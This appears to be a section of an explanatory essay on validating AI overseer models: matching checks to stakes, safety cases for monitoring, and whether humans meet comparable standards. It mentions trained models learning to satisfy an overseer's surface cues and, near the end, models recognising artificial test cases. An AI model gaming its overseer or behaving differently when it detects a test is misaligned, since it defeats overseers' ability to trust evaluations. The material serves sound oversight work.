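A second overseer can help by examining only the 10,009 flagged actions. If it has the same error rates as the first, about eight harmful actions and 100 harmless ones will remain flagged, and a person can review those in an afternoon. But far more false alarms will remain if the two overseers make the same errors, as models often do.

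### Matching the checks to the stakes

Running every check on an overseer that suggests improvements to a draft would be wasteful, so the table matches the checks to the damage an unnoticed error could do.

| Use | What a wrong verdict can do | What to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to someone who also reads the item | Waste the reader's time or mislead them | Chance-corrected agreement; both orders; a few dozen planted faults; whether readers can tell good advice from bad |
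| Reward in training | Teach the error to another model | The same, plus sensitivity and invariance for each likely surface cue, measured again on the trained model's answers |
| Sole approval | Let harm through with nobody looking | All of these, plus hundreds of planted faults of each serious kind; false alarms at realistic rates of harm; random human checks of approved items |

An overseer's errors matter least when it advises a human reviewer, provided the reviewer actually reads the item. If reviewers always accept its suggestions, the overseer is in effect the sole approver, whatever its official role.

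Training moves a model's answers towards whatever the overseer rewards, so developers need to repeat the checks during training and measure the final result independently of the overseer. If the overseer's scores rise while independent human scores stay flat, the model has probably learnt to satisfy a surface cue.

An overseer with sole power of approval should have to meet the same standard as other safety equipment. In industries such as nuclear power, operators write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. OpenAI took up the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026).

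When a safety case depends on monitoring, the overseer's accuracy is only one of the things to establish. The harmful action has to leave a trace in what the overseer sees, the overseer has to flag it, the alarm has to reach someone in time, and that person has to act on it. If these happen with probabilities of 95, 90, 95 and 80 per cent, each given the step before, then

$$0.95\times0.90\times0.95\times0.80\approx0.65$$

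so an overseer that catches 90 per cent of harmful actions stops only about 65 per cent of them. The cheapest improvement here may be to the response to alarms, which no test of the overseer would reveal. The argument also has to say when it stops applying, for example when the provider replaces the overseer or the agents start doing a new kind of work.

### Do people have to meet the same standard?

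Moore and Gottlieb's slides include a student's question about whether we could prove that people have moral competence if we held them to the standard set for language models. We probably couldn't. Nobody tests an experienced editor on 300 planted faults before letting them approve an article, and many human overseers would do badly on such a test. Conference reviewers did badly when researchers tested them with an inserted flaw.

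The objection is right that an overseer doesn't have to be perfect. If pharmacists miss 30 of 300 planted errors and an overseer misses 12, a hospital that rejects the overseer for those 12 keeps the less accurate check. Testers should therefore test people on the same items as the overseer wherever they can, as Calderon and colleagues' test does by design.

People face such tests too. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to check whether the screeners notice. Examination boards mark some scripts twice, and pilots return to the simulator throughout their careers. The tests are strictest in jobs where one missed fault could kill someone, and the demands on an overseer should be strictest there too.

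Another reason to demand more of a model than of a person is that a model is easier to test. A pharmacist would need days to judge three hundred planted faults, and she might soon guess that she was being tested. A model can judge them in minutes, and the tester can start a fresh session for each one so that the model can't learn from earlier items that this is a test. It may still recognise an artificial case, as the UK AI Security Institute's report on loss of oversight warns that models increasingly do. Faults taken from real incidents are therefore better, where an organisation has kept enough of them.
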